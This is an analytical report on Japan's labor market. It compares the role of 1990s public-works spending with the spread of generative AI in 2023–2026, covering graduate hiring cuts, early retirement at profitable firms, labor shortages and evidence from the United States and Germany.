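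The benefit from each new project declined. In most prefectures, an extra million yen of infrastructure per resident raised local economic efficiency at most half as much in 1998 as it had in 1975. By then the jobs had become an important reason to build, and in some places probably the main one. It would be more accurate to call this spending income support for rural areas, paid through builders, than make-work. That purpose also explains why the choice of project often seemed to matter little.

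Even wasteful public works can raise demand because workers spend their wages, which is why Keynes thought them better than leaving people idle. Kuttner and Posen accept that Japan came closer to building useless public works than any other rich country, but still find that the spending raised output. They also find that tax cuts raised output more per yen. If the aim had been only to increase demand, Japan could have built much less and cut taxes instead. But a tax cut would have done little for an unemployed builder in Hokkaido who had no income to tax.

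### What the jobs cost and how long they lasted

The estimated cost of a job differs greatly between the two methods. In fiscal 1990, 25.7 trillion yen of government construction supported about 5.3 million jobs by the input-output method, or a little under 5 million yen for each year of work. The estimated cost is much higher with the regional multipliers. Japan's output was about 500 trillion yen a year and its workforce about 65 million, so each worker produced 7.7 million yen on average. With a multiplier between 0.28 and 0.67, the government had to spend between 11 and 27 million yen to raise output by one worker's average.

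On the second basis, the increase of 8.9 trillion yen between 1990 and 1996 supported about 300,000 to 800,000 jobs. This rough conversion leaves out benefits that reached the whole country, and construction probably provides more jobs per yen of output than the average industry, so the true number probably lies between this range and the upper bound of 1.6 million. Even the low end is large compared with the roughly 7,000 people a year whom the Industrial Employment Stabilization Center has moved between firms.

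Public works spending helped builders, their suppliers and local shops for five or six years, mostly in rural prefectures. Construction employment peaked in 1997, and by the end of the decade Hokkaido had lost more construction jobs than it had gained. The spending did much less for laid-off clerks in Tokyo or graduates who could not find a first job, apart from whatever it did to keep the whole economy from shrinking further.

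Little of the money was meant to prepare people for different work. Employment support made up 5.9 trillion of the 205.5 trillion yen in all the packages and tax reforms from 1992 to 2008, less than 3 percent. New roads and ports could have created lasting jobs by attracting other employers, but the declining benefit of each project and the weak rural recovery after 2002 suggest that they seldom did. ENR reported in 2001 that young people were avoiding careers in construction and that about 6,000 construction firms had gone bankrupt the year before.

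The regional studies track prefectures rather than individual workers, so they do not show where construction workers went when the orders stopped. The delay must have been worth more to older workers. Six more years of work might have been enough for a man who was 55 in 1992 to reach retirement, but a man who was 35 would still have had to find another trade after turning 40.

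## Generative AI in Japanese workplaces, 2023 to 2026

Generative AI has come into Japanese offices during a labor shortage, whereas in the 1990s laid-off construction workers and new graduates competed for too few jobs. In October 2026 there were 119 job openings for every 100 job seekers. Some large companies plan to hire fewer graduates, and others are paying older employees to leave. There is little sign so far that AI is the main reason for the departures, and its role in the hiring cuts is uncertain.

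### How many employees use AI

According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market in Japan*, 8.4 percent of employees used AI at work and 6.4 percent used generative AI. These figures come from a survey of 22,000 workers that JILPT ran in May and June 2024, a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT. In October and November 2024, 11.6 percent of the roughly 20,500 working people surveyed by the research company Intage said that generative AI had become part of their own work. In the communications ministry's surveys of the general public, the share who had ever used generative AI rose from 9.1 percent in early 2024 to 26.7 percent in the next year's survey. Use at work in late 2026 is probably well above 8.4 percent, but the JILPT survey is still useful for seeing who started first.

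| Group | Share using AI at work, mid-2024 |
|---|---|
| All employees | 8.4% |
| Information and communications | 22.9% |
| Finance and insurance | 17.8% |
| Manufacturing | 8.9% |
| Hotels, restaurants and bars | 4.1% |
| Employees in Tokyo | 13.8% |
| Employees in Shimane, a rural prefecture | 2.5% |

Japan was well behind other rich countries. In an OECD survey of workers in seven of them in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, an average of 42.4 percent in finance and 29.3 percent in manufacturing used AI. Japanese workers answered more than two years later, so these figures understate the gap. The lag resembles the slow spread of compatible office software in the 1990s.

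Japanese AI users were more likely to be regular employees with high incomes, and to analyze information, solve problems or manage people. People doing routine work used AI less. The OECD connects this with another finding, that Japanese companies had tended to give repetitive tasks to non-regular workers rather than automate them. If regular employees can now do some of those tasks quickly with AI, a company may need fewer non-regular workers, even though few of them used AI themselves.

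Staff shortages don't necessarily lead companies to adopt AI. Employees used it more in companies with a moderate shortage than in those with enough staff, but employees in companies with a severe shortage did not. A badly understaffed company may have nobody free to introduce new software, or AI may already have turned some severe shortages into moderate ones. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Many employees also had no strong objection to AI, and 27.6 percent had no particular reason for not using generative AI. This suggests that use could rise quickly once employers found good applications.

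### Graduate hiring

In spring 2026, the news agency Kyodo surveyed 111 leading companies and found that 25 of them (23 percent) planned to hire fewer new graduates for the fiscal year starting in April 2027. The share had been about 12 percent a year earlier. For the first time in five years, more companies planned to cut graduate hiring than to increase it.

News On Japan's *AI Reshapes Japan’s Job Market*, a summary of the survey on an English-language news site, attributes much of this to AI but does not include the number of companies that named it. Some of the 25 said they were hiring more experienced people instead, which takes places from graduates without reducing the number of jobs. More of them mentioned digitalization and greater efficiency, which could equally mean generative AI or the kind of software that banks were installing in 2017. Companies had also expanded recruitment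 quickly after the pandemic, and some may already have hired enough people. The 23 percent is therefore the most that AI could explain, and the real share is probably lower.

Of the 111 companies in Kyodo's survey, 66 expected AI to replace some of their current work by around 2030. Among those 66, 51 expected it to replace 10 to 30 percent, 14 expected 40 to 60 percent, and one expected more than 70 percent.

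| Group likely to be affected | Companies choosing it |
|---|---|
| Non-regular and temporary workers | 56 |
| New graduates and younger employees | 53 |
| Midcareer employees and frontline leaders | 49 |
| Managers | 45 |
| Executives | 32 |

As in earlier cutbacks, non-regular workers and newcomers come first. But the differences are small, and 45 companies expected AI to affect managers, who were rarely the first to lose out when companies installed robots. The companies' managements made these forecasts and may be underestimating the risk to people like themselves.

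A rough calculation shows why hiring cuts alone might not be enough. Suppose AI replaces 20 percent of a company's work over four years, or 5 percent a year, and the company finds no new work for the affected employees. With 35-year careers, as in the Mizuho example, nearly 3 percent of its employees retire each year. Even if the company hired no one, it would still have surplus staff after four years. It would have to grow, rely on resignations, or pay some employees to leave.

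A second survey, from October 2026, asked more directly about AI. According to *"AI 효율화"⋯日기업 22%, 3년 뒤 채용 축소 검토* (최, 2026), a report for a Korean news site, 22 percent of the Japanese companies that responded were considering hiring fewer people within three years because of AI. They expected to cut hiring first in data entry, document preparation and back-office support, and to hire more people for data, digital and IT planning jobs. The survey deserves less weight than Kyodo's because the report does not identify who ran it or how many companies answered. These companies were also only considering cuts, while Kyodo's 23 percent had a plan for the following April, so the similar figures do not confirm each other.

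News On Japan's article also points to a reason graduates may fare better than the companies' answers imply. Large companies hire them partly as future managers, so a company that needs fewer people to draft documents today may still want a class of recruits to promote in 20 years. In that case, more of the adjustment would fall on older employees with unclear roles and on non-regular office staff.

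### Early retirement at profitable companies

Voluntary retirement programs used to be a late resort for companies in trouble. *80% of listed firms on TSE Prime are promoting layoffs* (2026), an article in Japan Press Weekly, which is linked to the Japanese Communist Party, reports that 68 percent of companies with such programs in 2025 were profitable. The article's headline is wrong. According to the text, 80 percent of these profitable companies belong to the Prime Market, the top section of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, which does not mean that 80 percent of Prime companies are cutting jobs.

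The number of people involved has grown quickly from a low level. The credit research company Tokyo Shoko Research counted about 10,000 places in listed companies' programs in 2024, roughly three times as many as in 2023. A few very large programs followed. News On Japan's *Japanese Companies Turn To Early Retirement* reports that 4,700 people applied to leave the electrical equipment maker Mitsubishi Electric in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026.

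Panasonic's program was the largest. In May 2025 the group announced about 10,000 job cuts, roughly half of them in Japan, and the number eventually reached about 12,000. That total includes jobs overseas, according to *Panasonic Bets on AI as Data Centers Become New Growth Engine*, published by News On Japan in October 2026, although News On Japan's June article describes all 12,000 as applicants for voluntary retirement. The group still employs more than 180,000 people.

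Panasonic's chief executive, Yuki Kusumi, justified the cuts by saying that the company had to become competitive enough to grow again, not that AI could do the work. The company has also sold its car electronics and housing businesses and combined warehouses. AI matters to Panasonic mostly as a source of orders from data centers, which buy its backup batteries and the capacitors that smooth the power supply to AI chips. The company's history is further evidence against AI as the main cause. Under its old name, Matsushita, it lost about 13,000 people to early retirement in 2001 and 2002, when it was making losses and generative AI did not yet exist.

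Other profitable companies have similarly mixed reasons for cutting jobs. Jiji Press' *More Profit-Making Companies Cutting Jobs in Japan* (2026) describes them as correcting an imbalance in their workforces at a time of rapid innovation. Many hired heavily around 1990, and university graduates who joined that year are now about 58, near the top of the seniority pay scale. The drug maker Daiichi Sankyo is offering early retirement for a second year in a row, although its business is sound and its pay is good. 印南's *〈再びMRに大ナタ〉第一三共が｢2年連続のリストラ｣へ* (2026) reports that the cuts again fall heavily on the sales representatives who visit doctors, and describes the cuts as a response to problems the company had long put off.

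AI plays some part in this. According to News On Japan's June article, companies are using the time AI saves to review how many people they need, and they want staff with different technical skills. A company that expects AI to reduce office work in 2030 also has a reason to offer early retirement in 2026, while it can afford to. That decision would be partly due to AI even if no software had yet replaced anyone. But a company with too many people in their late fifties would have much the same reason without AI, and the published totals do not distinguish between the two. Mizuho is unusual in naming AI as the replacement for the 5,000 administrative roles it plans to remove.

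Profitable companies can pay people well to leave. Some employees reportedly received 50 to 60 million yen on top of their normal retirement pay, compared with the 12 million that one carmaker offered a typical 50-year-old in 1994. People who take the money can still struggle to find another job. News On Japan interviewed Katsuo Okada, who left a large company at 57 after 34 years in sales, with extra pay worth two years' salary. He applied for nearly 100 jobs without an offer before an accounting office in his home town hired him. An adviser told him that small companies expect a recruit to win contracts in the first month and could hire someone in their late twenties for the same salary.

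Okada's case is one person's experience, but it fits how large firms train people. An employee who has moved between departments for three decades knows one company well, and a new employer has little use for that knowledge, even during a national labor shortage.

### The labor shortage

By the usual measures, few people in Japan are losing work. Unemployment was 2.4 percent in October 2026, or about 1.7 million people, according to Xinhua's *Japan's jobless rate unchanged at 2.4 pct in Oct* (2026). Employers had dismissed 410,000 of them, no more than in September, while 710,000 had left their jobs by choice. 日本時事新聞's *就業者6900万人、1953年以降で最多 10月の完全失業率は2.4％で前月と同じ* (2026) reports that 69 million people had jobs, before seasonal adjustment, 350,000 more than a year earlier and the most since comparable records began in 1953.

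Pay is also rising. Japan Today's *Major Japanese firms agree to raise wages by over 5%* reports that 146 large companies agreed to average increases of 5.37 percent in the 2026 wage talks, according to the final count by the business federation Keidanren. The average has now exceeded 5 percent for three years in a row, which last happened from 1989 to 1991. The 2026 figure includes the usual raise for another year of service, so pay scales rose by less, and inflation offset part of the gain.

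The information and communications industry is a good place to look for early signs of displacement because its employees used AI the most in 2024. It had the highest pay increase in the Keidanren count, 8.28 percent, and the biggest rise in job openings in October, 15.5 percent. Employers in the industry evidently still want more people. The figures do not show whether they want beginners, and a company could offer experienced engineers more pay while hiring fewer graduates.

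Small companies feel the shortage most. A record 442 went bankrupt in fiscal 2025 because they could not find enough staff or could not afford higher wages, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Biz Failures Hit 12-Year High in FY 2025* (2026). That was about 4 percent of all bankruptcies with debts of at least 10 million yen. Tokyo Shoko Research counted 333 labor-shortage bankruptcies from January to August 2026, 38.7 percent more than in the same months of 2025 (東京商工リサーチ, *賃金上昇、従業員退職による倒産が過去最多 8月の「人手不足」倒産 8月では最多の32件*, 2026).

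News On Japan's *Japan's Labor Shortage Pushes Small Businesses to the Brink* attributes more than half of the 240 cases between April and September to rising personnel costs, so a lack of applicants does not explain all of them. Restaurants in Kawaguchi, just outside Tokyo, lose part-timers to the capital, where the minimum wage is 84 yen an hour higher. One owner said that raising everyone's pay to match would cost too much. From the workers' side, this is how a shortage is supposed to work, since people leave employers who pay little for those who pay more.

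AI has already taken customers from translation companies. Their sales and profits have fallen for three years in a row, with profits down about 70 percent in total, according to Tokyo Shoko Research's *翻訳業が苦境、利益は3年で7割減* (東京商工リサーチ, 2026). Some have gone bankrupt because they could not compete with AI. This is the most direct evidence of AI replacing paid work in Japan. Many people in the industry work freelance, and when they get fewer orders, no company dismisses anyone or offers early retirement, so the loss barely appears in employee statistics.

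### Too many clerks, too few drivers and care workers

The national average of 119 openings per 100 applicants combines very different occupations. For years, public employment offices have had fewer than one opening per applicant for clerical work and several per applicant in construction or care. Forecasters expect the mismatch to grow. In a forecast that 新京报, a Beijing newspaper, cites without naming its author, Japan is short of 11 million workers by 2040 but has 1.8 million too many in clerical jobs.

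The larger number matches a 2023 forecast by the Recruit Works Institute, the research arm of a recruitment company. The institute expected Japan to lack about a million workers in transport, 660,000 in construction and 580,000 in care. Such forecasts estimate how many workers it will take to provide the services an aging population wants, then subtract the number likely to be available if people keep choosing jobs much as they do now. The result is not a prediction that 11 million jobs will stand empty, because wages would rise, some customers would go without, and employers would buy machines. The clerical surplus depends heavily on how much office work the forecasters expect AI to do, which is hard to know for 2040.

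Even if both numbers are accurate and all 1.8 million surplus clerks changed occupation, they would fill only about a sixth of the gap.

Kazuhiko Toyama, a management consultant who helped run a state agency for rescuing indebted companies in the 2000s, makes a broader argument from this mismatch in his book on the disappearance of white-collar work, published in Chinese as *白领的消亡* in October 2026. He argues that surplus office staff at multinational companies should move into what he calls essential work, such as care, transport, deliveries, infrastructure maintenance, shop work and farming. Local businesses in these fields account for about 70 percent of employment.

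Toyama accepts that few people would make the move at current wages. Essential jobs pay badly, he argues, partly because they are easy to enter and partly because investment has done little to raise output per worker. While Japan had too many workers, this was convenient. Government, unions and employers tacitly let low-productivity local firms absorb people who would otherwise have been unemployed. Now that workers are scarce, he thinks those firms should stop serving as a reservoir of jobs and compete to offer good ones. He measures their progress by value added per hour:

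labor productivity = total value added ÷ total hours worked

A company can raise productivity by using technology to save hours or by charging more for a better service, which leaves more money for wages. Toyama wants productivity in essential work to double, triple or even quadruple. His models are doctors and airline pilots, who earn high pay for essential work that is both skilled and practical. He says some skilled construction workers already earn more than 50,000 yen a day, or 13 million yen a year for a five-day week.

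Pay in construction partly supports Toyama's view. Large construction companies raised monthly pay by an average of 37,727 yen in 2026, the largest raise of any industry in Keidanren's count. Raising pay is harder in care because the government sets most of the prices that providers charge under long-term care insurance, so a nursing home that becomes more efficient cannot simply charge more. Higher pay there requires higher insurance premiums or taxes as well as better technology. Robots have so far helped nursing homes keep staff and add flexible jobs, but they have not produced anything like Toyama's high-earning professionals.

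Toyama's plan is more realistic for the young than for people already in office jobs. A 22-year-old can train as an electrician instead of joining a head office. Someone of 55 on seniority pay would have to take a large pay cut to start again as a care worker or driver, and might not be fit enough for the work. Toyama criticizes universities for turning out generalists whom companies then train for their own needs. Okada's applications led to another office job.

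### Companies that develop AI

There is still little research on how AI affects employment inside Japanese companies. In *Evidence on Firm Productivity, Organizational Restructuring, and Reallocation in Japan*, published in January, Inui, Kim and Kwon (2026) linked a large government survey of companies with patent records. They counted a company as an AI developer if it had applied for AI patents, and compared it with other companies before and after it began developing AI.

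Productivity fell around the time companies started developing AI and rose later, mainly in large companies that were already productive. The number of employees did not fall significantly, while the share of highly skilled workers increased. If the total held steady, the number of other workers must have fallen, through departures, retraining or different hiring. The economists do not conclude that AI caused these changes, because companies with good prospects may be more likely to develop AI.

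Patents are a poor measure of how companies use chatbots in their offices. An electronics company that patents an image-recognition method counts as an AI developer, while an insurer that buys software to process claims does not. The study's reassuring findings therefore apply to companies that make AI and have little bearing on the clerks whose work AI might do.

A smaller finding in the paper is that companies that developed AI tended to reduce their number of subsidiaries. This could matter for lifetime employment because a group with fewer subsidiaries may have fewer places to second or transfer workers, although the economists did not study such moves.

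### Young workers in the United States

American employers adopted AI earlier, and their payroll records show which workers are doing worse in more detail than any Japanese survey. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which processes wages for employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do.

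They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, total employment in these firms grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people who had worked in exposed jobs, there were now 89, when there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace:

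89 ÷ 110 = 0.81, a shortfall of 19 percent

The same calculation gave 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Young workers did worst in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

The gap arose because employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in these jobs were not leaving or losing them more often than before. American companies therefore adjusted much as Nissan did in 1983 and as German manufacturers did when they installed robots, although most American employees have neither lifetime employment nor strong legal protection against dismissal.

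Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The next table gives the main reason for caution. It shows how much less employment grew, in percentage points, in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, after they adjusted for other differences between the occupations. The estimates use firms with records back to 2018, and "n.s." again marks those not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

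| Differences taken into account | Aged 22–25 | Aged 35–40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | +0.1 (n.s.) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −1.1 (n.s.) |
| Working from home | −15.2 | +1.5 (n.s.) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (n.s.) | +1.3 (n.s.) |
| All three | −8.0 (n.s.) | +1.4 (n.s.) |

Higher interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap, but education accounts for about half. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Alternatively, AI may be best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's real effect. These two explanations cannot be distinguished with these data.

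Other economists have questioned the timing. Frank and colleagues, Iscenko and Curto Millet, and Tucker all found that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap had returned to about its earlier level by November 2022, and that the decline since then is new. A general slowdown in hiring could also explain the gap, because more people enter exposed jobs in their early twenties, straight from university. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree.

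The sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the revised study, that the gap is smaller in national surveys. Estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring also became more sensitive to the choice of method after they improved the data. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) matched a survey on chatbot use with employment records and found no measurable effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations, though their data end in 2024, before most of the widening in the American figures.

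The American gap is probably real, and AI is probably responsible for some of it, since the gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked and is largest where people use AI to replace work. The gap is weaker evidence for Japan, because the American figures count people on payrolls while Kyodo's survey recorded plans, and Japanese employers had been slower to use AI. Japanese graduates in 2026 can also still choose among many short-staffed employers, unlike the employment ice age generation, many of whom needed about ten years to catch up in job stability. An American-style cut in hiring could therefore do more lasting harm in Japan if the labor shortage ended.

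## Which conditions of the robot era hold for AI

A company that adopts AI can keep its staff if its sales grow almost as fast as its output per employee. The yearly change in the number of people it needs is

change in headcount = (1 + g) ÷ (1 + p) − 1

where g is the growth of output and p is the growth of output per employee. If p is larger than g, the company needs fewer people. It can still avoid dismissals as long as the fall is no larger than attrition, the retirements and resignations that it does not replace.

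At X Motor between 1970 and 1980, output grew by 11.1 percent a year and productivity by 9.1 percent, so the workforce could grow by 1.8 percent a year. The next table keeps productivity growth at 9.1 percent and shows what would happen in one year to a company with 1,000 employees at different rates of output growth. It assumes that 4 percent of employees leave each year, a little more than would retire in a firm with 35-year careers.

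| Output growth | Staff needed after a year | Leavers | New hires | Surplus staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1% (X Motor) | 1,018 | 40 | 58 | 0 |
| 9.1% | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 5% | 962 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| 2% | 935 | 40 | 0 | 25 |

With output growth of 5 percent, staff must fall by 3.8 percent. The company dismisses nobody, but it hires only two people instead of the 40 it would need to keep its size, so school and university leavers bear almost the whole adjustment. With growth of 2 percent, staff must fall by 6.5 percent, and even a hiring freeze leaves 25 people without work in the first year.

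A hiring freeze also becomes less effective the longer it lasts, because recent graduates leave much more often than core employees. After several years without recruits, the company has few people left who are likely to resign.

By the same formula, attrition of 4 percent a year can absorb annual productivity growth of up to about 4 percent if sales are flat and about 6 percent if sales grow by 2 percent. Few office businesses have sustained such fast productivity growth for long, so a large company could probably absorb moderate gains from AI without dismissals. The robot era is a poor guide if AI raises productivity much faster than this while sales stay sluggish.

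### Sales growth and the range of tasks

Cheaper production protected jobs in Japanese factories because customers bought more. AI could do the same for services that people would use more if they cost less, such as legal advice or custom software. But much office work, such as running an insurer's payroll, is overhead. Making it more efficient helps employment only if the savings lower the price of the final product and customers then buy more.

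Suppose a company has 1,000 employees on equal pay, 100 of them clerks, and no costs except wages. AI halves the clerical work needed for each unit of output, at negligible cost, so unit cost falls by 5 percent. If the company cuts its price by the same amount and sells 12 percent more, it needs 56 clerks and 1,008 other employees. Total staff grows by 64, although 44 clerks have to leave or change jobs. That increase in sales is roughly the response estimated for Japanese industry in the robot decades. If sales don't increase, the company needs only 950 people. A bank with an aging clientele in a shrinking region is probably closer to this second case.

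The example also depends on AI affecting only a tenth of the staff. X Motor's robots mostly did welding and in theory replaced 1.8 percent of its employees. Companies use AI in many departments at once. In *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) surveyed 440 German companies in 2025, all with about 50 or more employees and an elected works council. Of these, 55 percent used or were testing AI in IT, 47 percent in administration, 45 percent in sales and marketing, and 25 percent in human resources.

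Departments can use AI without replacing the people in them. About two thirds of the managers and works councils saw no effect on employment, and about a third saw a slight decrease. The World Economic Forum's *AI will transform work. Demographics will define the labour market*, an article from the recruitment companies Recruit and Indeed, cites Indeed's finding that generative AI could not fully replace any existing job. But a company can have surplus staff even if AI replaces no whole job. If ten people can do the work of eleven, the company needs one person fewer.

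### The pace of AI

Attrition reduces staff slowly. If AI reduces the staff a company needs by 20 percent over ten years, the need falls by 2.2 percent a year, and annual attrition of 4 percent leaves room to keep hiring. If the same reduction takes five years, the need falls by 4.4 percent a year, and attrition no longer covers it. X Motor took about ten years to install its 730 robots.

AI models are improving faster than they were. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating the pace of improvement at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of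 the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 and considers the result unsurprising. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

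Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organizations determine how soon this changes society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, so this finding could soon be out of date.

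Narayanan's best evidence about jobs comes from programming. Narayanan wrote in a separate note that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need software engineers. These companies release software moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. Narayanan thinks people will keep the work between tasks because it is hard to specify and therefore hard to hand over. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still expects future jobs to be radically different, but does not expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

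METR measured how fast models improve at one developer, while Kapoor and colleagues discuss how fast other organizations change, so both arguments can be right. The German survey partly supports Kapoor and colleagues. The share of companies using AI in regular operations rose from 50 to 62 percent between 2024 and 2025. Among the 160 companies that Krzywdzinski and Wotschack interviewed both times, the share using or testing AI rose from 30 to 41 percent in research and development and from 29 to 36 percent in production. In administration, sales and human resources, it rose by only one percentage point. Forty companies in the 2025 survey had dropped an AI application in IT after a trial.

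However, those interviews took place in 2025, before most of the acceleration. Also, a carmaker that wanted a better robot usually had to buy, install and program it, whereas a software supplier can improve a model that thousands of companies already use. Reorganizing an office around AI may take years, but further improvements after that could reduce the need for staff much faster than new generations of robots did.

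### Other jobs in the firm

Carmakers could move surplus welders to other jobs because robots did not take over most other factory work. Office staff have fewer safe jobs to move into. Banks planned to move clerks into sales, planning and customer advice, but AI can do part of that work too. Companies have also traditionally transferred surplus staff to subsidiaries, but subsidiaries can buy the same software as the parent company.

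So far, German companies have found many uses for the time AI saves. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack asked managers who reported productivity gains what they had done with them, and allowed several answers:

| Use of the productivity gains | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Improving products and eliminating errors | 82% |
| Reducing overtime | 70% |
| Creating more demanding jobs | 68% |
| Reducing the intensity of work | 47% |
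| Reducing staff | 40% |

Only a minority of companies cut staff, and nobody reported job losses on a massive scale, but 40 percent is high for companies with works councils at an early stage of adoption. Companies can also put only a limited amount of the time AI saves into improving quality and cutting overtime. Once a company has eliminated its overtime, any further time AI saves has to be used in some other way.

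### Skills that fit one firm

Long-serving office employees, like the welders who learned to program robots, have practical knowledge that their employer needs. They know its customers, its past mistakes and its unwritten procedures. Much of this knowledge is not in any document, so an AI model cannot easily learn it, and the employer has reason to keep the people who have it.

This advantage may be smaller for generalists. The OECD's *Reaping the benefits of AI for performance at work and job quality* suggests that Japan's hierarchical companies may gain less from AI because their staff are generalists without specialized expertise. Managers and professionals were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than clerical workers to say that AI had improved their performance a lot. In Japanese manufacturing, the share of AI users reporting improvements was 20.1 points lower among older workers than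 among younger ones, averaged over five aspects of work. The gap in seven other countries was 6.7 points.

Companies provided training as part of the robot bargain, but they have been slower to provide it for AI. The OECD's *Maximising the benefits of AI while ensuring the safety and trustworthiness* reports that about 30 percent of Japanese AI users had received training from their company, the lowest share among eight countries. Ireland had the highest, at 69 percent. In Japan, 34.1 percent of regular workers and 21.2 percent of non-regular workers had received training. The gap with other countries was largest among people aged 50 and over, whom large companies find hardest to place elsewhere.

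Japanese users who had both received company training and studied on their own were 19.7 percentage points more likely than those who had done neither to report that their performance had improved a lot. Well-run companies may both train more and use AI better, so training probably explains only part of this difference. Japan came last in training even though its survey took place two years after the others.

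### A union with a say

Joint consultation made robots acceptable to Japanese unions and might do the same for AI, but only 42 percent of Japanese AI users surveyed said their employer consulted workers about new technology. That was again the lowest share of the eight countries, while Germany had the highest, at 70 percent. The OECD also reports that employers were less likely to consult older and non-regular workers.

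No comparable figure exists for the robot era, so the survey doesn't prove that consultation has declined. But unions now organize only about 16 percent of Japanese employees, compared with more than half in 1949. Generative AI is easier to introduce without consultation than a robot line. A department can start using a chatbot without a building plan, and its employees may already be using one on their own.

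Consultation seems to help. According to the OECD, AI users in Japan who had been consulted were 17.8 percentage points more likely than other users to say their performance had improved a lot. As with training, this may simply be because better employers both consult workers more and do more to improve their performance.

### An aging workforce

Demography is more favorable now than in the 1970s. A company with many employees in their late fifties loses more people to retirement each year, and other employers are short of staff. The World Economic Forum article argues from this that mass unemployment is unlikely in aging societies and that the greater danger is people being in the wrong jobs. Recruit and Indeed make money by matching workers with employers, so they have a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but Japan's mismatch between clerks and care workers supports it.

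Aging can give only limited help. Japan's population aged 15 to 64 has recently been falling by less than 1 percent a year. That would offset a small yearly reduction in the demand for labor, but not one close to the 6.5 percent in the table. Higher retirement ages also slow attrition, since a company that must offer work until 65 waits five years longer for each departure. And a shrinking population takes out fewer loans and buys fewer cars and newspapers, which lowers g for companies that sell mainly in Japan.

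Aging probably protects a generation of workers better than it protects a company's staffing plan. A 58-year-old may retire before AI can do most of their job, but a 40-year-old has 25 years left to work. The shortage of care-home workers does little to help them if they cannot afford the pay cut that comes with moving into that work.

### Could other countries copy the arrangement?

A foreign company could copy any single Japanese practice, but it might not work without the others. Kambayashi and Kato cite research on "institutional complementarities", meaning practices that are beneficial only in combination. A company with lifetime employment benefits from training its staff, for example, because seniority pay keeps them from leaving, and an enterprise union can accept transfers because it represents people in both the old job and the new one. If an American company promised job security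 without the other practices, competitors could hire away its trained staff, and it would be left with a costly promise to those who stayed.

Most American employers can dismiss people at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Large employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. About 6 percent of private-sector employees belong to unions. Many states have programs that pay part of the wages of people on reduced hours, but few employers use them.

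American companies have more attrition. In the 1990s, the ten-year retention rate for established male graduates in the United States was around 40 percent. That means almost 9 percent left each year, enough to cover the 6.5 percent reduction in the table. Some of them were laid off, so the voluntary share was smaller, and resignations fall when other companies stop hiring. Still, high turnover lets an American employer shrink through attrition without making any promise to its staff. So far, young applicants seem to be the ones affected.

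Germany is a more useful comparison because it protects existing employees through different institutions. Workers in any plant with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council, which can contest dismissals and has a say over working hours and staff monitoring. Like lifetime employment, works councils mainly cover workers at large employers. In 2015 they covered 41 percent of all workers, but only 9 percent in plants with up to 50 employees and 89 percent in plants with more than 500.

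Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, studied German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched production workers there with similar workers in the same industry and occupation, then compared the effect of robots in plants with and without councils. They found that:

- works councils raised the share of workers who stayed at the plant by about 4 percentage points;
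- older workers, who had the most trouble finding new jobs, gained about 2 points in employment;
- wages of older workers and those doing routine manual tasks were about 3.5 percent higher, because councils prevented pay cuts;
- the gap in the share of workers receiving training widened from about 5 to 15 points around the time the robots arrived, then returned to 5.

Employees decide whether to set up a council, so plants with councils may differ from others in ways the economists could not measure. The results still show that German companies can keep and retrain people without Japanese-style lifetime employment or seniority pay.

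Findeisen and colleagues also found that councils made no difference to retention where replacement workers were hard to find, because companies there kept their staff anyway. Japan's labor shortage in 2026 likewise gives employers a reason of their own to keep workers, so weak consultation may do little visible harm until the shortage ends.

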